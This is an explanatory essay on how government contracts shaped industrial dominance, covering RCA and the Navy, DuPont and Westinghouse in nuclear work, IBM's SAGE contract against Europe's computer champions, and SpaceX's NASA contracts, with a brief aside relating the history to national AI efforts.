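The Navy got little control in return for its help. RCA's refusal to sell tubes surprised the officers who had pressed for the patent agreement. Hooper wrote to Young in December 1920 that a few people at RCA were determined to monopolise radio equipment. Young asked him in January to be patient, but four days later Hooper warned that the Navy might withdraw from its agreements with the company. More than a year passed before RCA relaxed its policy.

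At first the government had also held back one of RCA's competitors. In 1919 Daniels promised GE that he would not let Federal Telegraph build commercial transmitters while he considered the charter, which he could enforce because the Navy owned Federal's patents. Two years later the Navy gave the patents back so that Federal could build stations in China. Hooper, who had favoured a single American company, now told a US senator that monopoly was "a very bad thing". But Federal was short of money, and in September 1922 it set up a joint company with RCA for the China project. RCA took 70% of the shares.

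The Navy did not always favour RCA. It offered to license the government's radio patents, more than 140 of them, to any American company that would license its own patents in return. RCA refused these terms, while Westinghouse's radio company accepted them.

RCA's lawsuits and its reluctance to license other manufacturers angered the public, and Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. According to Time's *A Radio Monopoly?*, the Commission's 1923 report found that RCA had a "virtual monopoly". The Commission then accused eight companies, including RCA, GE, Westinghouse and AT&T, of planning to control the industry even after their patents expired, but it dismissed the complaint in 1928.

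RCA and GE defended themselves partly by pointing to the Navy. According to the newspaper report *A Short History of Radio*, GE's president, Gerard Swope, answered the Commission's charges by saying that GE "was induced to take the lead" to free American radio from foreign control. But without the charter, no law recognised RCA's special status. Aitken argues that a charter would have been a much safer defence against the charge of monopoly.

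The Justice Department brought an antitrust suit in 1930. It ended in 1932 with a consent decree, a court-approved settlement in which the companies accepted limits. GE and Westinghouse had to give up their shares in RCA, which became independent. By then RCA was making its own receivers, and the agreements that followed the decree allowed it to make transmitters too.

The decree broke up the group that owned RCA but left RCA very strong. In 1941 the FCC said RCA dwarfed its competitors in several industries. RCA owned two of the four national broadcasting networks, and about a quarter of the country's stations were affiliated with it.

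### Did RCA need the Navy?

Howeth, a naval captain, gives the Navy much of the credit for RCA, and Young wrote that the original idea was Hooper's. But RCA's leaders benefited from presenting the company as a patriotic project, especially once it faced antitrust charges. They also influenced how others told the story. Much of the detail about Wilson's message comes from what Young told the historian Gleason Archer in 1937, and Archer (1939), in *Big Business and Radio*, thanks RCA's president, David Sarnoff, for much of the help he received.

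Aitken is more cautious. RCA usually said that only the government had stopped the sale to Marconi, but he points out that the buyer and seller had not yet agreed on terms. He thinks it is impossible to know what would have happened if the Navy had stayed out.

Other historians put more weight on patents. *Research, Patents, and the Struggle to Control Radio* (Reich, 1977) argues that companies did a great deal of research to strengthen their bargaining positions with each other and preserve their monopolies. *Fundamental patents, national intellectual property regimes, and the development of new industries* (Scott and Spadavecchia, 2019) examines the light bulb in Britain, a method of creating a powerful vacuum that was patented in the United States, and radio in both countries. It finds that patents on which a whole product depended did much to determine who had monopoly power. If this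 is right, GE's patents would have given it a strong position in radio with or without the Navy.

But a strong position in manufacturing would not have made GE the dominant radio company. GE had no experience running a radio service and was trying to sell its best transmitter to Marconi, which did. Hooper recalled that after the armistice, the companies' representatives on a naval tube committee wanted to stop developing transmitting tubes because they saw no market outside the military. Without the Navy, GE would probably have remained a supplier to Marconi. The owners of the tube patents would still have needed an agreement, so they might well have formed a patent pool, but with a British-controlled company in RCA's place.

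The Navy therefore probably had more influence on which company dominated American radio than on whether one did. American Marconi had already become dominant without a government partnership. In 1915 the State Department twice refused to help the company expand in South America because of its foreign ties, and the company won few government orders before the United States entered the war. It lost its position once the government made clear that it would no longer tolerate a foreign-controlled company in long-distance radio.

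## The atomic bomb: industrial contractors under state direction

The US government had far more control over companies in the Manhattan Project than the Navy had in radio, where it had to persuade private companies to carry out its plans. The project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and some people now use its name for a proposed national AI effort. The government paid for the plants, took the patents and was the only customer. DuPont, the chemical company that produced the plutonium, accepted a fee of one dollar and left about a year after the war. Westinghouse began work on submarine reactors for the Navy a few years later and became one of the two leading sellers of civilian reactors.

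### The army and its contractors

In September 1942, General Leslie Groves took over the Manhattan Engineer District, the army organisation in charge of the project. A bomb needed either plutonium or uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235, and the army pursued both. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Union Carbide ran one uranium enrichment plant and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of the camera company Eastman Kodak, ran another. DuPont took on plutonium production, most of it at Hanford in Washington State.

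Groves wanted DuPont because it designed and built its own plants. According to *DuPont Company*, an official Department of Energy history, the firm had made 40% of the smokeless powder that the Allies used in the First World War. It had also built a powder works near Nashville, with a town for 30,000 workers. Groves told DuPont's executives in October 1942 that no other company could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer.

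DuPont hesitated because nuclear reactors were far outside its experience and it was already short of technical staff. Its engineers spent a week reviewing the research in Chicago, where physicists were building the first reactor. They concluded that regular production might be possible in 1945 if everything went well, but that the odds were poor. Groves still issued a letter of intent on 1 December, a day before the Chicago reactor produced the first controlled chain reaction.

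DuPont insisted on complete control of the plutonium work, and the Chicago scientists had to accept a subordinate role. So the army decided what DuPont would make but left the methods to the company. The B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* lists three reactors, a fuel factory and two chemical plants for extracting the plutonium. The army and DuPont built a camp for up to 51,000 people, and Time later gave the cost of the plant as $350 million. The plant was the largest single construction project of the war, and its three reactors produced all the plutonium for the first test explosion and the Nagasaki bomb.

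### One dollar and no patents

DuPont worked under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, in which the government pays all of a company's costs plus a set sum. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders refused any profit because they feared new accusations of war profiteering. The fee was one dollar. *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, an Isegoria blog post that quotes an insider's account, says this was for purely legal reasons.

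The government also accepted responsibility for any losses or liabilities. DuPont was worried about the unusual hazards of the work, and President Roosevelt initialled a letter explaining why the United States was accepting these risks. The insider's account mentions the workers who had painted luminous watch dials during the First World War, many of whom fell ill from the radium in the paint. DuPont's fears were reasonable, and decades later people sued it and other contractors over the long-term effects of plutonium production at Hanford.

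All patent rights from the work went to the government, as was general policy. *General Patents*, part of the army's Manhattan District history, describes a presidential directive to control the project through patents. Officials put a clause assigning rights to the government into every later contract and began renegotiating the older ones. A company could therefore spend years solving a new engineering problem and come away with nothing it could license or use to keep competitors out.

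DuPont seems to have given up little that it wanted. Its president, Walter Carpenter, had said from the start that the company did not intend to stay in atomic weapons. In September 1945 he asked Groves to find another contractor, and he refused the Secretary of War's plea to continue past October 1946. GE then took over Hanford.

In 1950 the government asked DuPont to build reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, to produce weapons material. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports that DuPont agreed to the same terms as at Hanford, including giving up its patents. The company also demanded full responsibility for the design and a letter from President Truman confirming that the project was vital to national security. It ran the plant until 1989. DuPont had one of the longest and closest partnerships with the state in the nuclear industry, but it never became a leading seller of reactors.

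### The state monopoly of 1946

DuPont could not easily have sold nuclear technology after the war even if it had wanted to. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control of the field to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Act made the Commission the owner of all fissile material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run these plants under contract, as GE did at Hanford, but they could not build their own.

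The Act also put much of the knowledge under state control. "Restricted data" covered everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. This applied to a company's own discoveries as well as to government secrets. Contractors could show such data only to people whom the FBI had investigated and the Commission had approved. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could bring the death penalty.

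The Act barred new patents on anything useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissile material, and it revoked existing ones and compensated their owners. The House of Representatives had resisted this part of the bill and at one stage voted for a version more favourable to patent owners. Patents on civilian uses survived, but the Commission could open essential ones to every company licensed to work in the field. The owner would receive a reasonable royalty but could not seek a court order to stop the licensee from using the patent. RCA had built its position in radio largely on the power to seek such orders.

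Congress also tried to prevent a private nuclear monopoly before there was a nuclear industry. Licences for civilian use had to be non-exclusive, and the Commission had to refuse them or attach conditions if they might help a company gain a monopoly. But the government kept the largest monopoly for itself and denied most of the technology even to Britain, whose scientists had worked on the bomb.

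### From submarines to power stations

The Navy's submarine programme gave two companies a way into the nuclear industry. In 1946 the Navy put Hyman Rickover in charge of developing nuclear propulsion for ships. *From Military to Early Civilian Applications* (Di Nucci, 2019) traces how the programme influenced the civilian market.

Reactors like Hanford's need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. Hanford used graphite. Submarines needed a much more compact reactor, and Rickover chose ordinary water under high pressure, which slows the neutrons and carries away the heat. Engineers call this a light water reactor to distinguish it from designs that use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

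Government scientists at Oak Ridge and at Argonne, near Chicago, did much of the early research. From 1948 Westinghouse developed the design with Argonne and completed a working prototype in Idaho in 1953. A second reactor went into the Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, in 1954. GE built a competing reactor cooled by liquid sodium for another submarine, the Seawolf, but it had persistent technical problems, and the Navy made the Westinghouse design its standard. By 1962 the Navy had 26 nuclear submarines in service and 30 under construction.

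Meanwhile the civilian market had opened. President Eisenhower announced his "Atoms for Peace" programme in December 1953, and the following year the U.S. Congress replaced the 1946 Act with a law that let private companies own reactors under licence. In 1962 a congressional committee set aside $20 million for large light water plants. The government kept its monopoly on uranium enrichment and sold the fuel at subsidised prices. This suited light water reactors, which need enriched uranium, unlike the British and French graphite reactors, which could run on natural uranium.

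The US government also helped the companies abroad. Under a joint programme with Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six western European countries, buyers could get cheap American loans and pay for their fuel later. To qualify, a plant had to use a reactor type on which American research was already well advanced, and an American manufacturer had to take a leading part. The programme sold only three plants, but Di Nucci considers it very important for bringing light water technology to Europe. The French company Framatome took a licence from Westinghouse in 1958.

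By the end of 1975, light water reactors dominated the world market and Canada's heavy water design was the only possible competitor left, according to a history quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. Westinghouse and GE were the two leading suppliers.

### Cowan's argument about lock-in

*Nuclear Power Reactors*, a 1990 paper by the economist Robin Cowan, used this history to test the economic theory of lock-in. According to the theory, a technology that improves with use can win because it started early, even if a competing one would have been better in the end.

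Suppose the cost of a reactor falls by 10% each time the number built doubles. If the first reactor of a design costs $100 million, the 32nd costs about $59 million. A new design might be 20% cheaper at the same level of experience, but its first reactor would still cost $80 million. Each buyer saves money by ordering the old design, so nobody pays for the early reactors that would bring the new design's cost down to about $47 million.

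Cowan's evidence is mostly about timing. In 1955 researchers were considering about 100 kinds of reactor, and the military controlled about 70% of reactor development programmes. Three years later only 12 types were still serious candidates. When civilian orders began in earnest, light water was "well advanced along its learning curve", in Cowan's words, and the alternatives never caught up. He attributes this largely to the Navy's early choice of light water and the heavy development that followed. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* adds that American safety rules developed around light water reactors, which makes it harder to license other designs.

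The weakest part of the argument is the claim that light water was inferior. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three situations that economists often confuse. An early choice may persist without doing any harm, it may turn out to be a mistake that nobody could have recognised at the time, or people may have known of a better option, been able to adopt it, and failed to do so. Only the last case shows that the market failed. The economics blog Offsetting Behaviour accepts that the case for lock-in with reactors is reasonable, but questions whether the choice was a bad one.

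The record of the alternatives partly supports this doubt. GE's sodium reactor was unreliable at sea. Britain's second generation of gas-cooled reactors failed technically and commercially, though poor design and management may explain that better than any flaw in the basic idea. Proponents of thorium, another nuclear fuel, say that governments neglected it because uranium and plutonium were useful for weapons, but Club Troppo's *Ideas that might not matter* (2012) finds India's experience with thorium unexciting. Nobody knows how any of these would have performed with as much money and practice as light-water reactors received.

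The historian Duncan Burn instead attributed the American success to the United States developing several designs in parallel before choosing, while Britain and France each committed to one. Di Nucci agrees that this mattered, but argues that Burn underrates the subsidies and the earlier military work. The two explanations are compatible, since government money paid for much of the parallel development.

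Westinghouse learned to build light-water reactors at the Navy's expense, years before there was a civilian market. Whether light water was the best design therefore matters little in explaining which companies became dominant.

### What the companies could take with them

DuPont also learned much at public expense. It had staffed the plutonium work partly from its research laboratory, which had grown after the success of nylon, according to the Nuclear Museum. Crawford Greenewalt, who managed relations with the Chicago scientists, later became the company's president. This experience is presumably why the government came back to DuPont in 1950. But the government was the only lawful buyer in the United States for a reactor that made bomb material, so DuPont could use its knowledge only to win more government work.

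Westinghouse's experience was easier to sell than DuPont's because submarine and power station reactors both use heat to make steam, and the basic design carried over. Westinghouse was also still working on reactors when Congress opened the market in 1954, eight years after DuPont left Hanford. Its advantage probably came more from know-how than from patents, because the Commission could also claim inventions that companies made under its contracts.

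GE's history supports this. It lost the contest to supply the Navy's standard reactor, but its engineers had gained enough experience for the company to enter the civilian market with its own light water design. If the Navy's choice of design had been all that mattered, GE should have fallen far behind.

Britain shows what can happen when companies are kept out of the work. The state did nearly all the early research in its own laboratories, and companies knew almost nothing about nine years of progress when it invited them to build power stations. Five groups of companies then built five plants, each so different that it was practically a prototype, so they had little chance to learn by repetition. Britain sold only two reactors abroad, one to Italy and one to Japan. British officials blamed unfair American subsidies, which were real, but British companies had also started with far less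 experience than their American competitors.

The comparison between DuPont and Westinghouse has an important weakness, because Westinghouse and GE already sold generators and other heavy equipment to power companies, while DuPont did not. Westinghouse and GE would probably have been among the main American reactor suppliers whenever a civilian market appeared. Without the Navy, that market might have developed later or around another design, and their lead over European manufacturers would probably have been smaller.

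The companies that first led in light water technology did not keep their lead permanently. The technology remained dominant after foreign licensees had learned to build it themselves. Framatome ended its original agreement with Westinghouse in 1981 and negotiated a new one, and France now promotes its own reactor designs, which still use pressurised water.

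## Computers: IBM's defence contracts and Europe's national champions

After the Second World War, the US government paid for much of the early work on computers, as it did for reactors. All the major American computer companies had federal contracts, but only IBM came to dominate the market. Britain and France later chose national champions and gave them money and orders, but neither caught up with IBM.

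### IBM before the computer

IBM's business was punched-card machines, which sorted and counted cards with holes that recorded data such as a worker's hours. History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM* puts IBM's share of the office machinery market at about 90% around 1950. That figure is more plausible for punched-card machines alone, since Burroughs and National Cash Register (NCR) also sold a lot of office equipment.

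The government had already contributed to IBM's growth. Haigh (2009), in *Computing the American Way*, notes that public agencies brought in only 1 or 2% of its revenue from 1930 to 1932. Within two years of the Social Security Act of 1935, IBM had supplied more than 400 tabulators and 1,200 keypunches to social security offices. New federal rules also made private employers keep careful records of wages and hours, so they needed machines too. IBM's revenue doubled between 1935 and 1940, then tripled by 1945 thanks to wartime contracts.

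IBM was slow to move into electronic computers. Its managers saw no commercial market for them, according to *Military Roots*, a chapter of the economist Kenneth Flamm's book *Creating the Computer*. IBM's senior engineers advised against building one for the government because this might weaken the company's patent position.

J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly were more optimistic. They had built the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, for the US Army, and in 1946 they left to start their own company. It was always short of money, and in 1948 it failed a security clearance. The government later cleared the two men, but by then they had missed several important contracts. In 1950 they sold the company to Remington Rand, IBM's old competitor in punched cards. Their UNIVAC computer reached the Census Bureau the following year and made Remington Rand the market leader.

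The Korean War led IBM to build the 701 computer. Thomas Watson Jr., the son of IBM's chief executive, persuaded his father that the government would take about twenty computers for the war effort. IBM paid for the 701's development itself but was counting on government customers. It built 19 and rented them for $20,000 a month each, when its other machines rented for about $300.

IBM's Washington office promised to sell fifty of the much cheaper 650s to the government. That was less than 5% of the more than one thousand IBM eventually sold, but the promise helped persuade the company to start production when nobody knew how many private customers there would be.

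### The SAGE contract

The largest government order came from the Air Force. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the Air Force wanted early warning of bombers approaching North America. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to regional centres, where a computer combined them into one picture of the sky. Operators picked out an aircraft by pointing a light gun at a screen, and the computer worked out how fighters or missiles could intercept it.

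SAGE's computers grew out of Whirlwind, a machine that MIT had started for a Navy flight simulator. The Navy was tired of the project's rising cost when the Air Force took over most of the funding. MIT and IBM then designed a production version together. Each SAGE centre had two, so that one could take over if the other failed.

IBM's *An atomic bomb kicked off the biggest computing project in history* reports that MIT's project leader, Jay Forrester, chose IBM partly because its research, factory and maintenance staff worked closely together. So the government was backing a company that already knew how to build and maintain complicated machines. IBM also took some risk to get the work. Watson agreed to build a factory before he had a production contract, according to History of Computer Communications' *Real-Time Computing*.

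The first centre opened in 1958 and the last in 1963. By then SAGE was out of date, because the Soviet Union had missiles as well as bombers. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) puts the total cost at $8 billion to $12 billion.

IBM built 56 computers for SAGE, and the National Research Council says it earned more than $500 million from them. The Computer History Museum's *SAGE* gives over $1 billion for the life of the system. IBM's own account gives a price of $30 million per computer, which would total almost $1.7 billion. The figures may cover different things, such as maintenance or equipment from other suppliers, so $500 million is best read as a low estimate.

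IBM says SAGE produced 80% of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. Air Force contracts brought in more than half of its computing revenue over the 1950s. But computing was still a small part of the company. History of Computer Communications quotes a Business Week article saying that IBM's revenue grew 17-fold in 15 years to $5.3 billion in 1967, which implies about $310 million in 1952. If $500 million from SAGE arrived evenly over ten years, it would have been $50 million a year, about a sixth of IBM's 1952 revenue. IBM could have survived without SAGE, though its computer division would have been much smaller.

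The government also paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and about 35% as late as 1963. Relative to its size, IBM had no more help with research than its competitors did. Flamm (2001), in *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research*, estimates that the government paid for perhaps 60% of research and development at computer hardware companies in the 1950s and about a third by the mid-1960s.

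### Who benefited from SAGE

Core memory was the most valuable invention to come out of Whirlwind and SAGE. Earlier computers stored data in special tubes that were expensive and often failed. Forrester replaced them with tiny magnetic rings, each of which stored a one or a zero depending on the direction of its magnetism. Whirlwind could read any of them in nine millionths of a second. Core memory displaced every other type of main computer memory within about five years and remained the standard until the early 1970s.

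IBM used core memory in its commercial 704 computer but could not keep the technology to itself, because MIT owned the rights and licensed them widely. Remington Rand's Univac division, RCA, GE, Burroughs and NCR all took licences. The most important computer patents of the 1950s were open to anyone who paid the royalty, whereas RCA had used its patents to keep other companies out of radio.

SAGE also trained programmers, who were then very scarce. The RAND Corporation wrote the software and in the process created a nonprofit company, the System Development Corporation. By 1963 this company had trained more than 10,000 people, and 6,000 of them had left for other businesses. It regarded training programmers for the whole country as part of its job, so it did not try to match outside salary offers. Any company, including IBM, could hire these people. Kenneth Olsen, who had worked on Whirlwind,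 founded Digital Equipment Corporation and later said it was based entirely on Whirlwind technology.

Manufacturing experience was harder to share. At the peak, 7,000 to 8,000 IBM employees worked on SAGE, and they learned to mass-produce core memory and to maintain computers that had to run day and night. IBM later used its experience of linking many users to one computer to build Sabre, a reservation system for American Airlines. IBM's own history also traces the programming language Fortran and the System/360 computers to SAGE, but those connections are looser. The National Research Council describes Fortran simply as the work of an IBM team.

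The Dr. Dobb's *History of Computing #1* suggests that without SAGE, IBM might have lacked the money or the technical knowledge to develop System/360, the computer family it announced in 1964. The argument about money is weak, because IBM puts the cost of System/360 at $5 billion, ten times the low estimate of its SAGE revenue, and only part of that revenue was profit. The argument about knowledge is better, because few companies had built so many large computers before.

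### Why IBM pulled ahead of its American rivals

Several of IBM's competitors had equally close ties to the government. Remington Rand bought Engineering Research Associates, a company that former Navy codebreakers had founded and that worked mostly for the Navy. Remington Rand also won the contract for a supercomputer at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. Burroughs, RCA and AT&T all worked on SAGE.

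IBM had most of the US computer market by the mid-1950s, Haigh reports, before the first SAGE centre opened. According to MN Computing History's *IBM in the Computer Era*, its share passed 60% with the 1401, a small business computer announced at the end of the decade. In the 1960s, IBM's share of mainframes (large computers for companies and governments) reached 70 to 80%, and people jokingly called IBM and its competitors Snow White and the seven dwarfs.

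IBM won without having the best machine. *Military Roots* says that IBM's first business computer, the 702, was generally considered inferior to the UNIVAC. But IBM had a much larger base of customers who already rented its punched-card equipment and relied on its staff to service it. Remington Rand had some of the same advantages, but on a smaller scale.

The state mattered more to the computer industry as a whole than to IBM's lead within it. Government money accounted for about three-quarters of the computer field in the 1950s, so without it every company would have developed computers more slowly. But IBM's competitors also received this money, so it cannot explain most of IBM's lead. SAGE was the biggest contract and probably widened the gap. Without SAGE, IBM would most likely still have become the largest American computer company, perhaps a few years later and after stronger competition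 from Remington Rand.

### Britain: ICL

Britain started at least level with the United States in the science of computing. Its wartime codebreakers had an electronic computing machine, Colossus, two years before the ENIAC was ready. The University of Cambridge probably had the first full-scale stored-program computer, which kept its instructions in memory along with its data. But Britain struggled to turn this work into a company that could compete with IBM.

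By the 1960s Britain had several computer makers, all much smaller than IBM. The government encouraged them to combine, and in 1968 the two largest remaining groups merged to form International Computers Limited (ICL). The state took a minority shareholding and gave the company research grants. Government departments also favoured ICL when they bought large computers, which gave it a protected group of customers at home.

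ICL was smaller than IBM but had a similar history. One of its predecessors, the British Tabulating Machine Company, had sold punched-card equipment under licence from IBM and built codebreaking machines during the Second World War. So ICL, like IBM, inherited business customers who were used to renting machines, though ICL's were mainly in Britain and its former colonies.

The government later increased its shareholding in ICL, then sold it in 1979. By 1981 ICL was close to collapse, and ministers who said they opposed industrial subsidies rescued it by guaranteeing its bank loans. ICL survived partly by using technology from the Japanese company Fujitsu, which bought control of it in 1990. The state had kept a British computer maker in business for two decades but had not produced a serious rival to IBM.

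### France: the Plan Calcul, CII and Bull

France had a strong computer company, Bull, which also began in punched cards. When Bull ran into financial trouble, GE took control of it in 1964. The US government then held up the export of powerful American computers that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme. The French government concluded from these events that it could not depend on American suppliers.

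In 1966 the French government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry. Bull now belonged to an American company, so the planners merged the computer businesses of several French industrial groups into a new champion, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII). CII received research money and could count on public orders, but it started with few commercial customers, and its competitors included Bull, which had many more.

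CII then joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in an alliance called Unidata. This could have given all three a larger market, but France left in the mid-1970s and merged CII with Bull, which the American company Honeywell had taken over from GE. In effect, France had spent ten years building a competitor to Bull, its own leading computer company, before combining the two. The state nationalised Bull in 1982, covered heavy losses and began selling its shares in the 1990s.

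### Why the champions failed

The size of the home market mattered. Designing a computer and writing its software costs about the same whether the company sells a hundred machines or a thousand. If that work costs $100 million, it adds $1 million to the cost of each machine when the company sells a hundred, but only $100,000 when it sells a thousand. IBM could spread these costs over its American sales and then sell the same machines in Europe. Haigh notes that by 1973 IBM's foreign operations brought in almost half its revenue and most of its profit.

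A company with a small home market can survive by exporting, but European governments made this harder for each other's champions. Each government favoured its own champion when it bought computers, which closed some of the best foreign customers to the others. Unidata was an attempt to solve this problem, but it failed for political reasons before anyone could tell whether it would work commercially.

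Another explanation is that the governments supported weak firms. The timing fits, since IBM was already dominant when Britain and France created their champions, while the US government had hired IBM at the start of the industry. This also makes the comparison less fair than it looks, because governments are most likely to rescue companies already in trouble, and many of those would fail even if the support helped. Strong companies also failed. GE and RCA were among the largest American manufacturers and had government contracts, but both stopped making mainframes in the early 1970s.

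Protection from competition may have done more damage than the subsidies. A government department that has to buy from ICL or CII gives the company little reason to improve. American agencies were generous but demanding customers. For the Livermore supercomputer, the government made companies compete for the contract and required transistors instead of vacuum tubes. The National Research Council says the transistor requirement alone advanced the state of the art.

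Japan is a problem for this explanation because it also protected its computer makers and gave them public money, and one of them later bought ICL. But Japan supported several companies that kept competing with each other, which suggests that backing a single champion was a bigger mistake than keeping out foreign competition.

Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that state planning works well when a country is copying existing technology and badly when nobody knows what will succeed. French planners could set sensible targets for established industries, but computers changed too quickly for them. But France was trying to catch up with IBM in 1966, which is the kind of task Frey expects planners to do well. His argument is stronger if computers were changing so fast that catching up required as much invention as leading.

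Frey applies the same reasoning to AI and warns against relying on national champions, which would include China's chosen AI firms as well as American ones. Part of his evidence is out of date. He points out that large language models had become 10,000 times bigger but still scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of reasoning. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version. Frey's historical argument does not depend on these scores, but the newer result makes it harder to claim that the largest AI companies are following the wrong approach.

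### The US government against IBM

The Justice Department repeatedly sued IBM while other parts of the US government were making the company richer. In 1932 the department accused IBM and Remington Rand of illegally forcing customers to buy overpriced cards for their machines. The government won in the Supreme Court in 1936, the year IBM made its first deliveries to the Social Security Administration.

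The next antitrust case began in 1952, the year IBM started work on SAGE, and ended in a consent decree in 1956. IBM had always preferred to rent out its machines, which kept customers dependent on it and prevented a second-hand market. The decree required it to offer them for sale as well, on reasonable terms, and to license its patents to competitors. IBM still reached its largest market shares after the decree.

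In 1969 the Justice Department sued IBM again, this time for monopolising the market for general-purpose computers. The Air Force's SAGE contract from the 1950s came up in this case too, as part of the argument over whether IBM had won its market fairly. *US vs IBM Exhibit 14971* (1980), a history of the industry, has a section on how the project affected IBM's position.

The government never won a verdict in the 1969 case, but the lawsuit may still have changed the industry. IBM had included software and support in the price of its computers, so independent software companies had to compete with something customers thought of as free. In 1969 it began charging for much of this separately. Frey says antitrust policy forced the change and that it helped start-ups like Microsoft. "Forced" is a little strong, because no court had ordered IBM to do this, but it had good reason to while the government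 was trying to break it up.

The Justice Department dropped its antitrust case against IBM in January 1982. Five months earlier, IBM had launched its personal computer, with an operating system from Microsoft. Microsoft kept the right to sell the software to other manufacturers, who were selling cheaper copies of IBM's machine within a few years.

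## Space launch: SpaceX, its rivals and their government customers

SpaceX had not yet put anything into orbit when NASA, the US space agency, chose it in 2006 to develop a cargo service for the International Space Station. IBM, by contrast, was already large and profitable when the US government hired it to build computers for air defence. SpaceX now carries most of the world's payload to orbit, and its rise is the best recent example of how much an anchor customer can help a company. But some rivals that received at least as much government help fell behind.

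### NASA's early money

Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and paid for much of its early work himself. NASA planned to retire the Space Shuttle and needed another way to supply the space station. In 2006 it signed development agreements with SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, and expected both to raise private money as well. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise enough, so NASA ended its agreement and brought in Orbital Sciences in 2008, according to the wiki site Fandom. The programme cost about $800 million, and NASA's *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (2014) describes it as a change from the agency's traditional way of working. A few hundred million dollars of that went towards SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, Zapata reports in *The Opportunity in Commercial Approaches for Future NASA Deep Space Exploration Elements*.

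SpaceX still came close to failing. Its first rocket, the small Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit in September 2008. Black Enterprise's *SpaceX’s Market Share In The Commercial Space Launch Industry* (2026) describes the company as on the brink of bankruptcy that year. In December NASA awarded SpaceX and Orbital contracts to deliver cargo to the station. SpaceX's contract was worth several times what NASA had spent on Falcon 9, although neither Falcon 9 nor the Dragon capsule that would carry the cargo had flown. The contract gave investors reason to believe the company would have a paying customer if the rocket worked. Falcon 9 first flew in 2010, and Dragon reached the station in 2012.

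In 2014 NASA hired SpaceX and Boeing to fly astronauts to the station, and gave Boeing the larger award. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) quotes an agency document that compares the arrangement to "getting a taxi ride to low-earth orbit". SpaceX carried its first astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner capsule first flew with a crew in 2024, and had such serious problems that the astronauts came home on a Dragon.

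### How fixed-price contracts work

DuPont's cost-plus contract at Hanford had covered whatever the work cost. Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on the total in advance. NASA divided the total into payments for milestones, such as a design review or a successful engine test, and made each payment only when the company reached the milestone.

Suppose a company expects to spend $100 million developing a capsule but ends up spending $150 million. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the $150 million plus a fee. If the two sides had agreed on a fixed price of $110 million, the company would lose $40 million. But if it built the capsule for $80 million, it would keep $30 million. The fixed price therefore gives the company a strong reason to save money. The government can also stop paying early if the work goes badly, as NASA did with Rocketplane Kistler.

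The Space Review argues that cost-plus contractors have little incentive to control costs. Its example is NASA's Space Launch System, a very large rocket whose production cost has reached $2.5 billion per vehicle.

Fixed prices do not make every company efficient, though. *As NASA increasingly relies on commercial space, there are some troubling signs* reports that Boeing lost more than $2 billion on Starliner and fell seven years behind schedule. The contract protected taxpayers from most of that loss, but NASA did not get the second crew service it wanted. The prospectus for SpaceX's share sale, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), warns that SpaceX also has to absorb any cost overruns on its fixed-price contracts.

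Ownership mattered at least as much as price. NASA bought a delivery service and SpaceX kept ownership of the rocket, so the company could sell Falcon 9 launches to satellite operators and improve the design for its own purposes. DuPont, by contrast, had left Hanford with no patents and could not lawfully sell what it had learned to private customers.

### What Falcon 9 would have cost the traditional way

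NASA used a cost model to estimate what Falcon 9 would have cost under its usual methods. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives two sets of results, in 2010 dollars:

| Estimate | Traditional approach | Commercial approach |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $3,977 million | $1,695 million |
| Revised after a visit to SpaceX | $1,383 million | $443 million |

The visitors had found that Falcon 9 used more off-the-shelf hardware, and more technology from Falcon 1, than the original estimate assumed. SpaceX said it had spent about $300 million on Falcon 9 and $90 million on Falcon 1, and NASA verified these figures.

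In the revised estimate, the traditional approach is three times as expensive as the commercial one, partly because its total includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and unexpected costs, which the commercial total leaves out. Without these items, the traditional total is $900 million, about twice the commercial one. In setting up the model, NASA also assumed that a fixed-price project would have stable requirements, an efficient team and no government oversight. Part of the estimated saving therefore came from these assumptions, and another company with the same contract might not have achieved it.

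SpaceX's actual spending is better evidence, since it was close to the lower estimate. Payload's *Rocket Development Costs by Vehicle* reports that European governments spent $4.4 billion developing Ariane 6. That rocket is more powerful than the first Falcon 9, but probably not by enough to explain a tenfold difference in cost.

### United Launch Alliance and the military market

While NASA was supporting new companies, the Air Force relied on two established contractors, Boeing and Lockheed Martin. In 2006 they combined their government launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), which left the military with a single company to launch its large satellites. The Pentagon supported the venture anyway because it wanted to keep two families of rockets available in case one had to stop flying. The Federal Trade Commission allowed it with conditions.

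For most of the following decade, ULA launched nearly all large American military and spy satellites. On top of the price of each rocket, the government paid it to keep its launch sites and staff ready. ULA's partnership with the state was closer than SpaceX's and carried much less risk. It probably gave the company little reason to cut prices or look for commercial customers.

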